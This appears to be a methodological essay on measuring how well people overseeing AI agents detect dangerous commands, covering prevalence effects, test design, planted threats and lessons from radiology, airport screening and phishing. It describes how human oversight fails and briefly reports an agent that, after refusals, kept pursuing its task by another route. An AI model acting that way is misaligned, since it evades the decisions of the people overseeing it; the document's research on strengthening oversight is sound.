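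This game also rewards people who refuse every command without reading it. They earn an average of 14 points per command (34% of 100, minus 66% of 30), compared with 28 for a careful player, but they can answer more commands in the same time. If refusing takes one second and reading takes six, a minute of blind refusal earns about 850 points and a minute of careful play earns about 280.

Freezing the game for two seconds after each error narrows the lead to about 370 points against 260. The freeze acts as a penalty because a careful player, who earns nearly five points a second, loses about nine points during it. This applies only when time is limited. Participants who review a fixed number of items for a flat fee would find the freeze annoying but lose no earnings.

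A more reliable fix is to set the penalty for blocking a benign command high enough that blind refusal loses points at any speed. At this prevalence, the penalty must exceed about 52 points. A penalty of 60 would work, but it would also lower the careful player's best rates from 93% and 30% to 88% and 21%. A designer who changes the scoring partway through, as the browser game's author did, should therefore report the results before and after the change separately.

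When threats are rare, participants may approve every command without reading it. At 1% prevalence, approving everything in the original version of this game earns 8.9 points per command, and reading every command and applying the best criterion earns 9.3. Few people would read every command for an extra 0.4 of a point. The penalty for a miss would have to exceed 990 points before blind approval lost points on average. But a designer who raises the penalty as threats become rarer also removes much of the reason for people to become more reluctant to reject commands, and may wrongly conclude that prevalence has little effect. Designers should use the same scoring at every prevalence they compare.

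Real payments influence participants. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes two experiments in which incentives reduced the low-prevalence effect. Navalpakkam and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalized misses, while Hadjipanayi and colleagues gave high rewards for finding the rarest targets. Participants paid a flat fee have to guess how bad each error is, and their guesses will differ. If there are no real stakes, experimenters should at least tell participants what would follow from each kind of mistake.

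### Saying who made the item

People may check the same work differently depending on who they think produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list beside the exercise marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grader, chosen at random.

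The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one. When the suggestion was too harsh, the average distance was about 1.4 points with the "colleague" label and 1.6 with the "AI" label. When it was too lenient, the averages were about 1.9 and 1.8, which is not a significant difference.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label widened the gap by 22% for harsh grades. That figure comes from a statistical model adjusted for the teachers' characteristics and location, in which the difference is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. By both estimates, the label mattered less than the suggestion itself. Accepting the 5 unchanged would have left a gap of three points, so teachers corrected only about half of an obvious error even when they thought a colleague had made it.

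The explanation is less certain than the effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent, and their analysis links the AI label on harsh grades to higher ratings of the grader's ability. But elsewhere in the paper they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. Younger and more technologically confident teachers seemed to defer most to the harsh AI grade, but the researchers advise caution about such group differences.

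The experiment does not give a detection rate, because each teacher judged one exercise and the outcome was a distance in points. It does show that researchers cannot assume results from human-written errors apply to an AI's errors, or the reverse. A study of agent oversight should tell participants truthfully that an agent proposed the commands. If researchers also want to measure the effect of the label, they should show the same commands under both labels, with errors in both directions.

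### Adding prompts from a screening program

An overseer may also see a program's assessment of each item. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, showed students 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which had a cancer. A program's prompts marked suspicious areas with a red box. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had the box around the cancer, 20 had it in the wrong place and 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a box.

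Students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when there was no box. Kunar attributes this pattern to over-reliance, but some reliance was sensible. Overall prevalence was 10%, but cancer was present in 26% of the images with a box (80 of 305) and only 3% of those without one (20 of 695). By the formula for the best criterion, people should therefore need much more evidence to report cancer when there is no box. To work out how much of the loss in detection is over-reliance, we need to compare people's criterion with the best one for each kind of image.

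The timing of the prompt also affected error rates. When the box appeared with the image, students missed 26% of cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of healthy images. When they answered first and could then choose to see the program's opinion, they missed 32% and raised false alarms on 17%. They asked for the opinion on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. In a second experiment, Kunar always showed the prompt after the first answer and let people change their answers. They missed fewer cancers than when the prompt appeared with the image, and raised no more false alarms.

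People may look less carefully at first when they know that help is coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of an image before prompts appeared than when they expected no prompts. An agent-oversight experiment that shows warnings beside some commands should therefore record participants' answers before and after the warning, and include a group that never sees warnings. It should report detection separately for threats with a correct warning, a misleading warning and no warning, because a single average depends on how often the warning program was right.

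### Being watched

Participants often know that someone will examine their answers, and this may make them more careful than they would be at work. Miyazaki tested a strong form of observation by having 100 students search for tools among other objects, and analysed the results of 97. In one session, two cameras filmed the students, who knew a stranger would analyse the recording. In the other, there were no cameras.

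| Prevalence | Misses, filmed | Misses, not filmed | c, filmed | c, not filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.7% | 33.4% | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.3% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The difference in misses was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Filming reduced misses by less than three percentage points, while lowering prevalence from 50% to 2% raised them by about 25. Miyazaki concludes that filming changed the criterion but did not affect d′. However, d′ was slightly higher under filming at all three prevalences (p = 0.068), so better searching may have contributed to the drop in misses.

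The students without cameras were still in a laboratory, with a computer recording every answer and telling them when they were wrong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding cameras to a test. The difference between a test and work that nobody checks could be much larger. Participants should be told about any monitoring that real overseers would know about, plus whatever else the law or an ethics board requires them to be told.

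### Deception, disclosure and debriefing

If a threat is unannounced, researchers have to withhold some information from participants. University researchers who want to mislead participants normally need an ethics board's permission to waive part of informed consent, so it makes sense to use no more deception than the research question requires.

Some studies give participants a false or distracting purpose. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), participants played an employee who read five emails, one of them phishing. The instructions avoided the words "security" and "phishing" and presented the survey as being about email habits and misunderstandings. Braz and colleagues instead told developers truthfully that the study aimed to improve code review, but did not mention the security flaws until each developer had submitted a review. A true but general description is easier to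 defend than an invented one, and participants who guess the full purpose have less reason to feel tricked.

Telling participants the full purpose of a study does little harm when the study is about reasoning or ability, but it would ruin a measurement of habit. The participants in *Falling for Phishing* (2021) knew from the beginning that the study was about phishing, because the researchers wanted to understand how people decide what to do with an email. The researchers argue that this disclosure respected informed consent, helped participants talk openly about phishing emails they had received, and avoided confusion if someone guessed the purpose halfway through.

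When debriefing participants, researchers should explain what they hid and why, show the threats, and let participants withdraw their data. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of simulated phishing at a company, employees learned of the experiment only afterwards, through an internal email that let them opt out, and fourteen did. If people who fell for a threat are more likely to withdraw, the measured detection rate will be too high, so researchers should report the number of withdrawals with the results.

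Before revealing the study's purpose, the experimenter should ask participants what they thought it was. Excluding those who guessed can lower the measured detection rate, because noticing a threat is one of the things that makes people suspicious. Suppose 20 of 100 participants stop a dangerous command, and 10 of them say afterwards that they suspected a test, as do 5 of the other 80. Excluding all 15 lowers the detection rate from 20% to 12%, because 10 of the 15 had stopped the command. The main result should include everyone, with the rate after exclusions reported beside it.

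Once debriefed, participants cannot take part in another unannounced test of the same kind, and they may tell their colleagues. Researchers can therefore measure each person's habits only once, and have to do so before the announced test.

Readers can judge the framing only if they can see it. The exact wording of the following should accompany the results, for every condition:

- the advertisement and the title that participants saw
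- the instructions, including anything about how common threats were, and the share of threats in the practice items
- the question on each item and the labels on the answer buttons
- feedback messages and when they appeared
- points, payments, penalties and delays
- the stated source of the items, and any warnings or prompts, with how often these were right
- what participants knew about recording or monitoring
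- the question about suspicion, and the debriefing

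## Choosing between a game, a laboratory and a workplace

Before choosing where to run a study, the designer needs to know how people supervise agents in the job the result is meant to describe. Otherwise, even an experiment with careful instructions and fair scoring can test something that overseers rarely do at work.

### How people supervise agents at work

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could select more than one method of overseeing an agent. The last column of the table adds the kind of test closest to each method.

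| What people do | Share of respondents | Closest kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% | Monitoring a run in progress |
| Check the result once the agent has finished | 52.3% | Reviewing finished work and its log |
| Set limits beforehand | 50.5% | Replaying recorded actions against the limits |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% | None |
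| Review changes step by step | 30.8% | Judging one item at a time |

A game that shows one command at a time resembles the last row, the least common of the five. Most of these people also see permission prompts. When asked how they handle them, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The survey also excluded anyone who had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so it probably understates how many people let agents run freely.

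Overseers at work also object to different things than participants in most experiments do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of 203 developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. An experiment whose only threats are destructive commands therefore leaves out most of the reasons developers give for stopping an agent. To recognise those other problems, participants need to know what the user wanted.

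Some failures do not fit into a one-item test. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An overseer approving the agent's commands one by one would have had to notice a missing step, which would not appear among the items to approve.

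Each of the other forms of supervision needs its own measure of success. Someone watching a run succeeds by stopping the agent before harm occurs, so the experimenter has to record whether and when they intervened. Someone who reviews the work afterwards cannot prevent harm but may be able to undo it, and has to find the problem in a long record. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. A realistic test of review would hide one bad step in a record of that length. To test preset limits, an experimenter can replay a recorded stream of actions and count how many threats and benign actions the limits would block.

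Many people combine several forms of oversight, in which case the detection rate for approvals measures only one of them. If preset limits block half of all threats and a person stops 20% of the rest, the two together stop 60%. The 20% understates how well the whole system protects the user, but the 60% is not the person's detection rate because it includes threats the limits blocked.

### Two mammography studies that seem to disagree

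An experiment that copies the form of a job may not produce the same detection rate as the job. Radiology is a good test case because radiologists judge one patient's images at a time both in the clinic and in experiments.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared how radiologists read the same mammograms at work and in the laboratory. The radio station WBUR had reported the comparison in 2011. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in the laboratory in about three hours. The values of d′ and c in the table follow from the two error rates.

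| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Most of the gap in misses came from the criterion. With their clinical d′ and the laboratory criterion, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers. The remaining five points of the gap reflect the higher d′ in the laboratory. That difference in d′ could easily be chance, because the clinical figures rest on single readings of 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases. The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible enough for others to find. All six laboratory readers caught the same seven, and at least one reader caught each of the other eight.

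Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that rarity alone caused the change. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic. But a motivated radiologist also wants to spare healthy women needless tests. Flagging a healthy case in the laboratory doesn't lead to such tests, and that difference alone could make people more willing to flag cases there.

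The criterion also moved much less than the formula for the best criterion predicts. If the consequences of misses and false alarms stay the same, going from 50% to 1% prevalence should raise c by almost 3, but the difference here was 0.44. Perhaps the radiologists brought their clinical habits into the laboratory.

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) appears to show the opposite. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had judged in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. Their original clinical decisions were better than their laboratory ones (p = 0.035) and varied less between radiologists (p < 0.01). According to *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011), the clinical readings were better on average at both catching cancers and clearing healthy women. About a quarter of the laboratory cases were abnormal.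 The radiologists knew that the set contained extra abnormal cases but were told to judge it as if they were screening, which may have limited any change in their criterion.

Both results can be right, because moving from the laboratory to the clinic can change both skill (d′) and caution (c). In the laboratory, radiologists with a d′ of 1.6 and a neutral criterion would catch 79% of cancers and flag 21% of healthy cases. If the rarity of cancer in the clinic raises c to 0.3 and d′ stays the same, they would catch 69% and flag 14%, much the pattern that Evans and colleagues found. But if the clinic also gives them better information and d′ rises to 2.4, they would catch 82% and flag 7%, which is better than in the laboratory on both measures. Evans and colleagues used the same case material in both settings, so their clinic probably offered no such advantage.

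Better information could well explain some of the clinic's advantage over the laboratory in other studies. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that in two earlier studies favouring the clinic, readers had computer prompts or extra images only for the clinical reading. Soh and colleagues had ten readers reread 200 of their own cases. When earlier mammograms were available for comparison, agreement with the clinical decisions was about 0.72 on Kendall's W, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two readings under identical conditions agree at about 0.77. Without the earlier mammograms, agreement was 0.69. Whether readers sat in their own clinic or in a laboratory made little difference. This suggests that in a study of agent oversight, supplying the project's history matters more than reproducing the office.

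Readers in the same study tended to catch more cancers in the tests than they had in the clinic, but the choice of cases alone could explain this. The researchers aimed for ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that the reader had missed, which sets the clinical detection rate for those cases at 50%. A reader who catches any given cancer 70% of the time would score about 70% on rereading those 20, with no change in ability. Similarly, a company's staff would seem to do better in a test than at work if the test consisted largely of dangerous commands they had approved, and worse if it consisted mostly of threats they had caught. Designers should choose threats without regard to whether anyone caught them.

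Boone and colleagues searched more than 11,000 abstracts and found only 12 studies of how conditions like these affect people who interpret medical images. Three of the studies compared laboratory with clinical performance. In all three, readers performed better in the clinic, although in one the gap narrowed when laboratory readers received the clinical information. The reviewers suggest that the gap also arises because laboratory decisions have no consequences and because doctors often do research readings at unsocial hours on top of their normal work.

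Three more of the 12 studies varied prevalence. In one, detection of blood clots in the lungs rose from 60% to 75% when the share of abnormal scans was raised from 20% to 60%. The other two, from a single research group, compared prevalences between 2% and 28% and found no significant change in accuracy. But their accuracy measure stays the same when people change only their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target, so the studies could not rule out more misses at low prevalence.

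An experimenter needs at least three conditions to separate the effect of rarity from that of setting: rare threats at work, rare threats in the laboratory and common threats in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues considered testing rare threats in the laboratory impractical. Showing 50 cancers at 1% prevalence requires 5,000 mammograms, or about 150 hours per reader at the pace of their laboratory session. Commands are much quicker to judge. At six seconds each, 5,000 commands take a little over eight hours, which ten people could divide into 50-minute sessions.

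### Whether experience protects people

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the low-prevalence effect in newly trained airport screeners, so their results do not show whether years of practice would remove it. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience still missed more cancers where cancer was rare, although their study changed the setting as well as the prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in their pooled experiments. Together, these findings give little reason to expect experts to be immune to the effect.

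Rarity may nevertheless reduce experts' detection rates less than novices'. Suppose that a novice with a d′ of 2 and an expert with a d′ of 3 both move their criterion half as far as would be ideal if misses and false alarms were equally bad. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the novice's detection rate drops from 84% to 44%, and the expert's from 93% to 77%. The expert starts with more skill and needs a smaller shift, because the best criterion is closer to neutral when threats are easier to distinguish. An experiment on novices can therefore exaggerate how much rarity would affect professionals, even if both groups make the same fraction of the ideal shift.

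People can know about risks without being skilled at spotting them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Both findings rest on self-reports, but they are a reason not to assume that people in risky jobs check more carefully.

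### Moving scenes and continuous monitoring

Watching an agent work is more like monitoring a changing scene than judging still pictures. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that required a driver to respond. With feedback after each clip, 16 participants missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when 4% did. Another 32 people missed 36.6% at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%, though each saw only five hazards at the lower prevalence.

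Letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect, so accidental responses were not the main cause. Some participants also read that people often miss rare events, along with an instruction to look out for rare hazards. This made no significant difference, but with 16 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. Caruso and colleagues note that the effect disappeared without feedback on each clip, with people missing 26.6% of hazards at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%.

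These participants were not driving, but Kosovicheva and colleagues describe an earlier study in a driving simulator, where people followed a route and reported every bus and motorcycle they saw. They were slower to notice whichever kind of vehicle was rare, so the effect of rarity also occurs when people are busy with another task.

Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, had people watch 8 to 20 grey discs fade in and out and report any that stayed faint for too long. The low-prevalence effect appeared here too, even though the "rare" events had a probability of 25%, against 75% for the frequent ones. Half the participants also had to respond to a red circle that occasionally flashed up, an idea borrowed from the aquatics community. This narrowed the gap in detection rates between rare and frequent events, but only because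 people missed more of the frequent ones, so the gap alone would have wrongly suggested that the extra task helped.

Continuous monitoring also complicates the false-alarm rate, because a run has no fixed number of benign items. Suppose that someone watching an agent for an hour catches 80% of threats and raises ten false alarms. If the experimenter divides the hour into one-minute windows, the false-alarm rate is about 17% and d′ is 1.8. With five-second windows, the same behaviour gives a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a d′ of 3.0. False alarms per hour, reported with the share of threats that the overseer stopped in time, are a better measure. If a study reports d′, readers need to know the window length, because d′ values are comparable only when they use the same one.

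### What a game changes

Games can collect many decisions (Airport Scanner yielded 200 million trials), so they suit studies of very rare threats and long lists of threat types. But players and their circumstances differ from overseers at work in several ways, some of which raise the detection rate while others lower it.

People choose whether to play a game, and who plays may affect detection rates more than which tasks the game imitates. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers rated how much autonomy they give agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between kinds of work for 2%. Detection may not vary in the same way, but to compare groups, researchers should at least ask players about their jobs and usual approval habits.

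Players also do nothing but judge commands. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Boone and colleagues describe a clinic that switched to reading mammograms in batches. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, with no significant change in the number of cancers found, which the researchers credited to reduced disruption. This was a before-and-after comparison in one clinic, but it suggests that uninterrupted play could make people look more skilled than they would be when judging commands between other tasks.

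The lack of real consequences could move the criterion either way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, so players who regard the game as harmless may approve more. But refusing a command in a game doesn't delay the player's own work, so players may refuse more readily than they would on the job.

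In a workplace, an agent may keep pursuing a task after a refusal. One practitioner refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route complied with the earlier refusals. A game that moves to the next item after each refusal counts that refusal as a success, even though it might only have delayed the threat.

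Games are best suited to threats that a stranger can recognise in seconds. Deleting a home directory is dangerous in almost any project, but deleting a particular folder may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. The browser game's high detection rate for obviously destructive commands is therefore weak evidence of how often people notice that an agent is deleting the wrong folder.

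An overseer needs context to judge whether a command fits the task. Two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and someone who has no task cannot apply that test. Missing context hides reasons to stop some commands and to approve others, so it should lower d′. Context can also mislead. Boone and colleagues describe an experiment in which 129 doctors at a conference diagnosed endoscopy cases. Only 23% gave the same diagnosis for two identical cases when the researchers supplied misleading background information. An agent's plausible explanation of a dangerous command could have a similar effect, but a game that showed only the command would not measure it.

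### What can carry over

A detection rate from a game or a laboratory is a poor estimate of the rate at work because so many conditions affect it. A ranking of threat types by detection rate is more likely to hold in both settings. Suppose that people at work recognise each type of threat as well as players do, but are more reluctant to object, by the same amount for every type. If the benign curve is centred at 0 and the cut-off is k, the detection rate for each type is Φ(d′ − k), so the higher cut-off at work lowers every rate but leaves the ranking unchanged.

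In an invented example, obvious deletions have a d′ of 3 and disguised data leaks a d′ of 1.5. Players with a cut-off of 1 catch 98% of the deletions and 69% of the leaks. Overseers at work with a cut-off of 2.5 catch 69% of the deletions and 16% of the leaks. Both groups catch deletions more often, but the gap is 29 percentage points in the game and 53 at work. A designer could therefore use the game to decide which threats need attention first, but not to estimate how much worse overseers are at catching leaks than deletions. The order also stays the same if overseers approve a random share of items unread, because this reduces the detection rate for every type of threat by the same proportion.

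The ranking of threat types by detection rate can change when the setting affects some types more than others. If data leaks are common in the game but rare at work, their detection rate will probably fall the most at work. Hurried overseers who read only the start of a command will miss threats at the end. A developer who has followed the agent's session may easily spot a request that makes no sense for the task, even if strangers in a game nearly always miss it. The experimenter can check some of this in the game by comparing the rankings from hurried and unhurried players, or from novices and professionals. If the order differs between those groups, it is unlikely to hold at work.

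The direction of an effect can also carry over from the test to the job if its cause is present in both. The low-prevalence effect has appeared with X-rays, road scenes and moving discs, and the clinical results are consistent with it. In the road experiments, however, it depended on feedback that many jobs do not provide. A warning label that helps undistracted players may do nothing for someone busy writing code. Before relying on a result like this, the designer should repeat the comparison with the job's feedback and competing work.

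Overseers can do better at work than in an experiment, even when the experiment's participants know they are looking for threats. Gur and colleagues' radiologists knew that their laboratory set contained extra abnormal cases, and still did better in the clinic. Some designers nevertheless treat the detection rate of such participants as the most that overseers could achieve at work, which assumes that overseers at work have no better information and no easier threats to find.

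Comparing participants' behavior with records of ordinary work is an inexpensive way to check any test. If users refuse 3% of prompts at work and participants refuse 30% of benign prompts in the test, the participants are applying a different standard, whatever their detection rate. Similar refusal rates and reading times remove two obvious reasons to doubt that detection in the test matches detection at work, though they do not prove that it does.

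Games are most useful for ranking many types of threat and for finding commands that confuse people. A laboratory is better for measuring the effect of one feature while everything else stays the same. Estimating the detection rate in a particular job requires data from that job, usually collected by planting known threats in real work.

### A checklist for matching a test to a job

Designers should answer the questions in the first column for the job before they build the test. If they publish the answers with the results and note where the test differs from the job, readers can judge how closely the test resembles their own work.

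| Question about the job | How to match it | Likely result of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person approve actions, watch a run, review afterwards or set limits? | Test the same activity, with its own definition of success | The rate describes a different activity |
| Who supervises, and how well do they know the project? | Recruit those people, or test a small group of them alongside other participants | The rate may move either way |
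| What goes wrong there? | Include overreach and misunderstandings as well as destructive commands, whether or not anyone caught them | Obvious threats raise the detection rate |
| How common is each type of threat among the items people see? | Use the same shares, or test several levels | Common threats usually raise the detection rate |
| What do people know when they decide? | Show the task, the earlier steps and the agent's explanation | Missing information lowers d′, though removing misleading information can raise it |
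| What else are they doing? | Give participants the same main task | Undivided attention raises the detection rate |
| How long do they spend on each item, and how long do they work without a break? | Copy the time pressure and the length of an uninterrupted stretch | Short sessions miss any later decline |
| What do they learn about their mistakes? | Give the same feedback, with the same gaps | Feedback after every decision usually lowers detection of rare threats |
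| What does each kind of error cost them? | Reproduce the costs, or describe them truthfully | The criterion may move either way |
| What can the agent do after a refusal? | Let it try another route | The test counts delayed threats as stopped |
| Which safeguards act before the person does? | Run them first and show only the items that reach the person | Both prevalence and difficulty may be wrong |

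## Planting known threats in real work

A planted threat is a known, harmless imitation inserted into an overseer's ordinary work to see whether the overseer catches it. Real threats are hard to use for measurement because they are rare and the ones people miss often stay unknown. Evans and colleagues planted mammograms in a working clinic. Anthropic did something similar by swapping the text of one permission prompt per session, although its testers were doing a study task. Airports and many employers routinely plant threats.

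### How to plant a threat

For an overseer who approves an AI agent's commands, the procedure has six steps.

1. Build harmless imitations of the threats that matter. For example, the prompt can show a command that deletes a customer database while the system holds back the agent's actual command.
2. Ask experts who did not build the plants to judge them, mixed in with real items. If the experts can tell which items are fake, overseers may too. If experts with plenty of time would approve a plant, approving it is not clearly a mistake, so leave it out.
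3. Choose at random when each plant appears and who sees it. Insert some benign items by the same route, because otherwise a slight delay or odd formatting could give every threat away. These items also provide a false-alarm rate.
4. Record the decision, how long it took and what the overseer opened before making it.
5. Intercept the consequences. Approving a plant must not run it, refusing it must not derail the agent, and someone must be ready to call off the security team if the overseer raises the alarm. Then show the agent's actual command for a real decision.
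6. Decide in advance whether to tell the overseer immediately, later or never.

Telling overseers immediately that a threat was planted lets them get back to work, but it teaches them that most threats are tests. If one item in 200 is a plant and one in 10,000 is a real threat, about 50 of every 51 threats are plants. An overseer who has just caught a dangerous command could reasonably assume it is another test, and might not report it. Waiting until the end of the shift to tell them avoids some of this, but someone may spend hours investigating an attack that never happened. Regular feedback can also shift overseers' criterion, as it does in the laboratory.

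### Fictional threats at airports

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Airports usually add fictional threats to the images of 1% to 4% of bags, and this one added them to 2.9%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat is fictional. If it is, the screener inspects the image again without it. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

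The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the results to monitor screeners, keep them attentive and give them practice with items they seldom see, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Managers check the scores every month, and screeners who score below a secret target must take remedial training. GAO also found that some airports had not sent complete results to the national database, which made the results less useful for improving training. In Britain, the government approves the image libraries that airports may install. It updated its list in December 2025, according to the change record for the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025).

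A screener's score on planted images overstates how many real threats that screener would catch. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items hidden in bags, a lower rate than for the planted images. Still, screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. If an average screener has a 79% chance of finding the item in a covert test, one whose planted-image score is a standard deviation higher has about an 85% chance.

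One reason for the gap could be that some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport that contained planted threats. They judged 34% of the images to have a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the threat was placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was placed in a bag.

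To measure how much this matters, the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the images with and without the threats in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). Threats that lay at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to spot, but they raised the airport's overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out images of bags with simple contents had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten points, and a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag. For an agent's commands, the equivalent mistake would be to plant every threat as a short command on its own line when real ones may sit at the end of a long script.

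Scores can also rise because people remember the planted threats. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over the four years, and they could not tell whether screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

They also could not calculate a false-alarm rate, because the system counted every bag that screeners rejected, and many of these contained oversized bottles or other forbidden items that were not threats. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no fictional threat in it. That message should make them more worried, because any suspicious object they saw was really in the bag.

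### Simulated phishing

Employers also send their staff imitation phishing emails and count how many people click. *Peering into the Phish Bowl* (Neil, Dawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes the Phish Scale, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed to help interpret these click rates. The scale rates how hard an email is to recognise as phishing, based on visible cues, such as spelling mistakes or a false sender address, and how well the story fits the recipient's work.

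Without such a rating, a change in the click rate can easily mislead. Suppose that 5% of staff click on easy emails and 25% on hard ones. If an employer sends equal numbers of each in January, the click rate is 15%. If four-fifths of the emails in June are easy, it falls to 9%. The employer might credit a training course held in March for the drop, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Comparisons between departments have a similar problem, because a fake invoice is much more plausible to an accountant than to a laboratory technician.

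Copying real attacks does not guarantee realistic difficulty. Neil and colleagues applied the scale to 59 real phishing emails and found an average of about 13 cues in each. The emails came from public collections of attacks that recipients had reported, so the sample excludes attacks that nobody noticed. Unnoticed attacks probably contained fewer cues, so plants modelled on the reported ones may be too easy to detect.

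A low click rate is also weak evidence of detection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees click on a planted email, 150 report it and the other 750 do neither. Although 90% didn't click, only the 15% who reported the email have clearly detected the threat, because many of the 750 may never have opened it. Even the reporting rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, such as the share of genuine emails that staff report.

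### How planting changes what it measures

Suppose one item in 10,000 is a real threat and the experimenter plants a threat in one item in 200. Threats then make up about 0.51% of what the overseer sees, roughly 50 times their natural share. Because of the low-prevalence effect, the planted threats raise the detection rate they are meant to measure.

The table estimates this effect for an overseer who judges 200 items a day, has a d′ of 2 and, as in the earlier tables, makes half the ideal criterion shift.

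| Items planted | Share of all items that are threats | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Working days to collect 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 10% | 0.05% | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 13% | 0.09% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% | 24% | 0.34% | 500 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.51% | 38% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 in 50 | 2.0% | 51% | 2.4% | 25 |

An experimenter who plants one threat per 200 items would measure a detection rate of 38%, nearly four times the overseer's rate without plants. Planting one per 1,000 reduces the distortion, but the measured rate is still more than double the rate without plants, and collecting the same number of plants takes about two years. At one per 10,000, the distortion is only about three percentage points, but collecting that many plants takes 5,000 working days, or about 20 years.

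Planting threats at a low rate is practical if they are spread over a team. If 50 overseers each judge 200 items a day and one item in 10,000 is a planted threat, the team will see 100 planted threats in 100 days. This gives a detection rate for the team but almost no information about any individual, because each person sees only about two.

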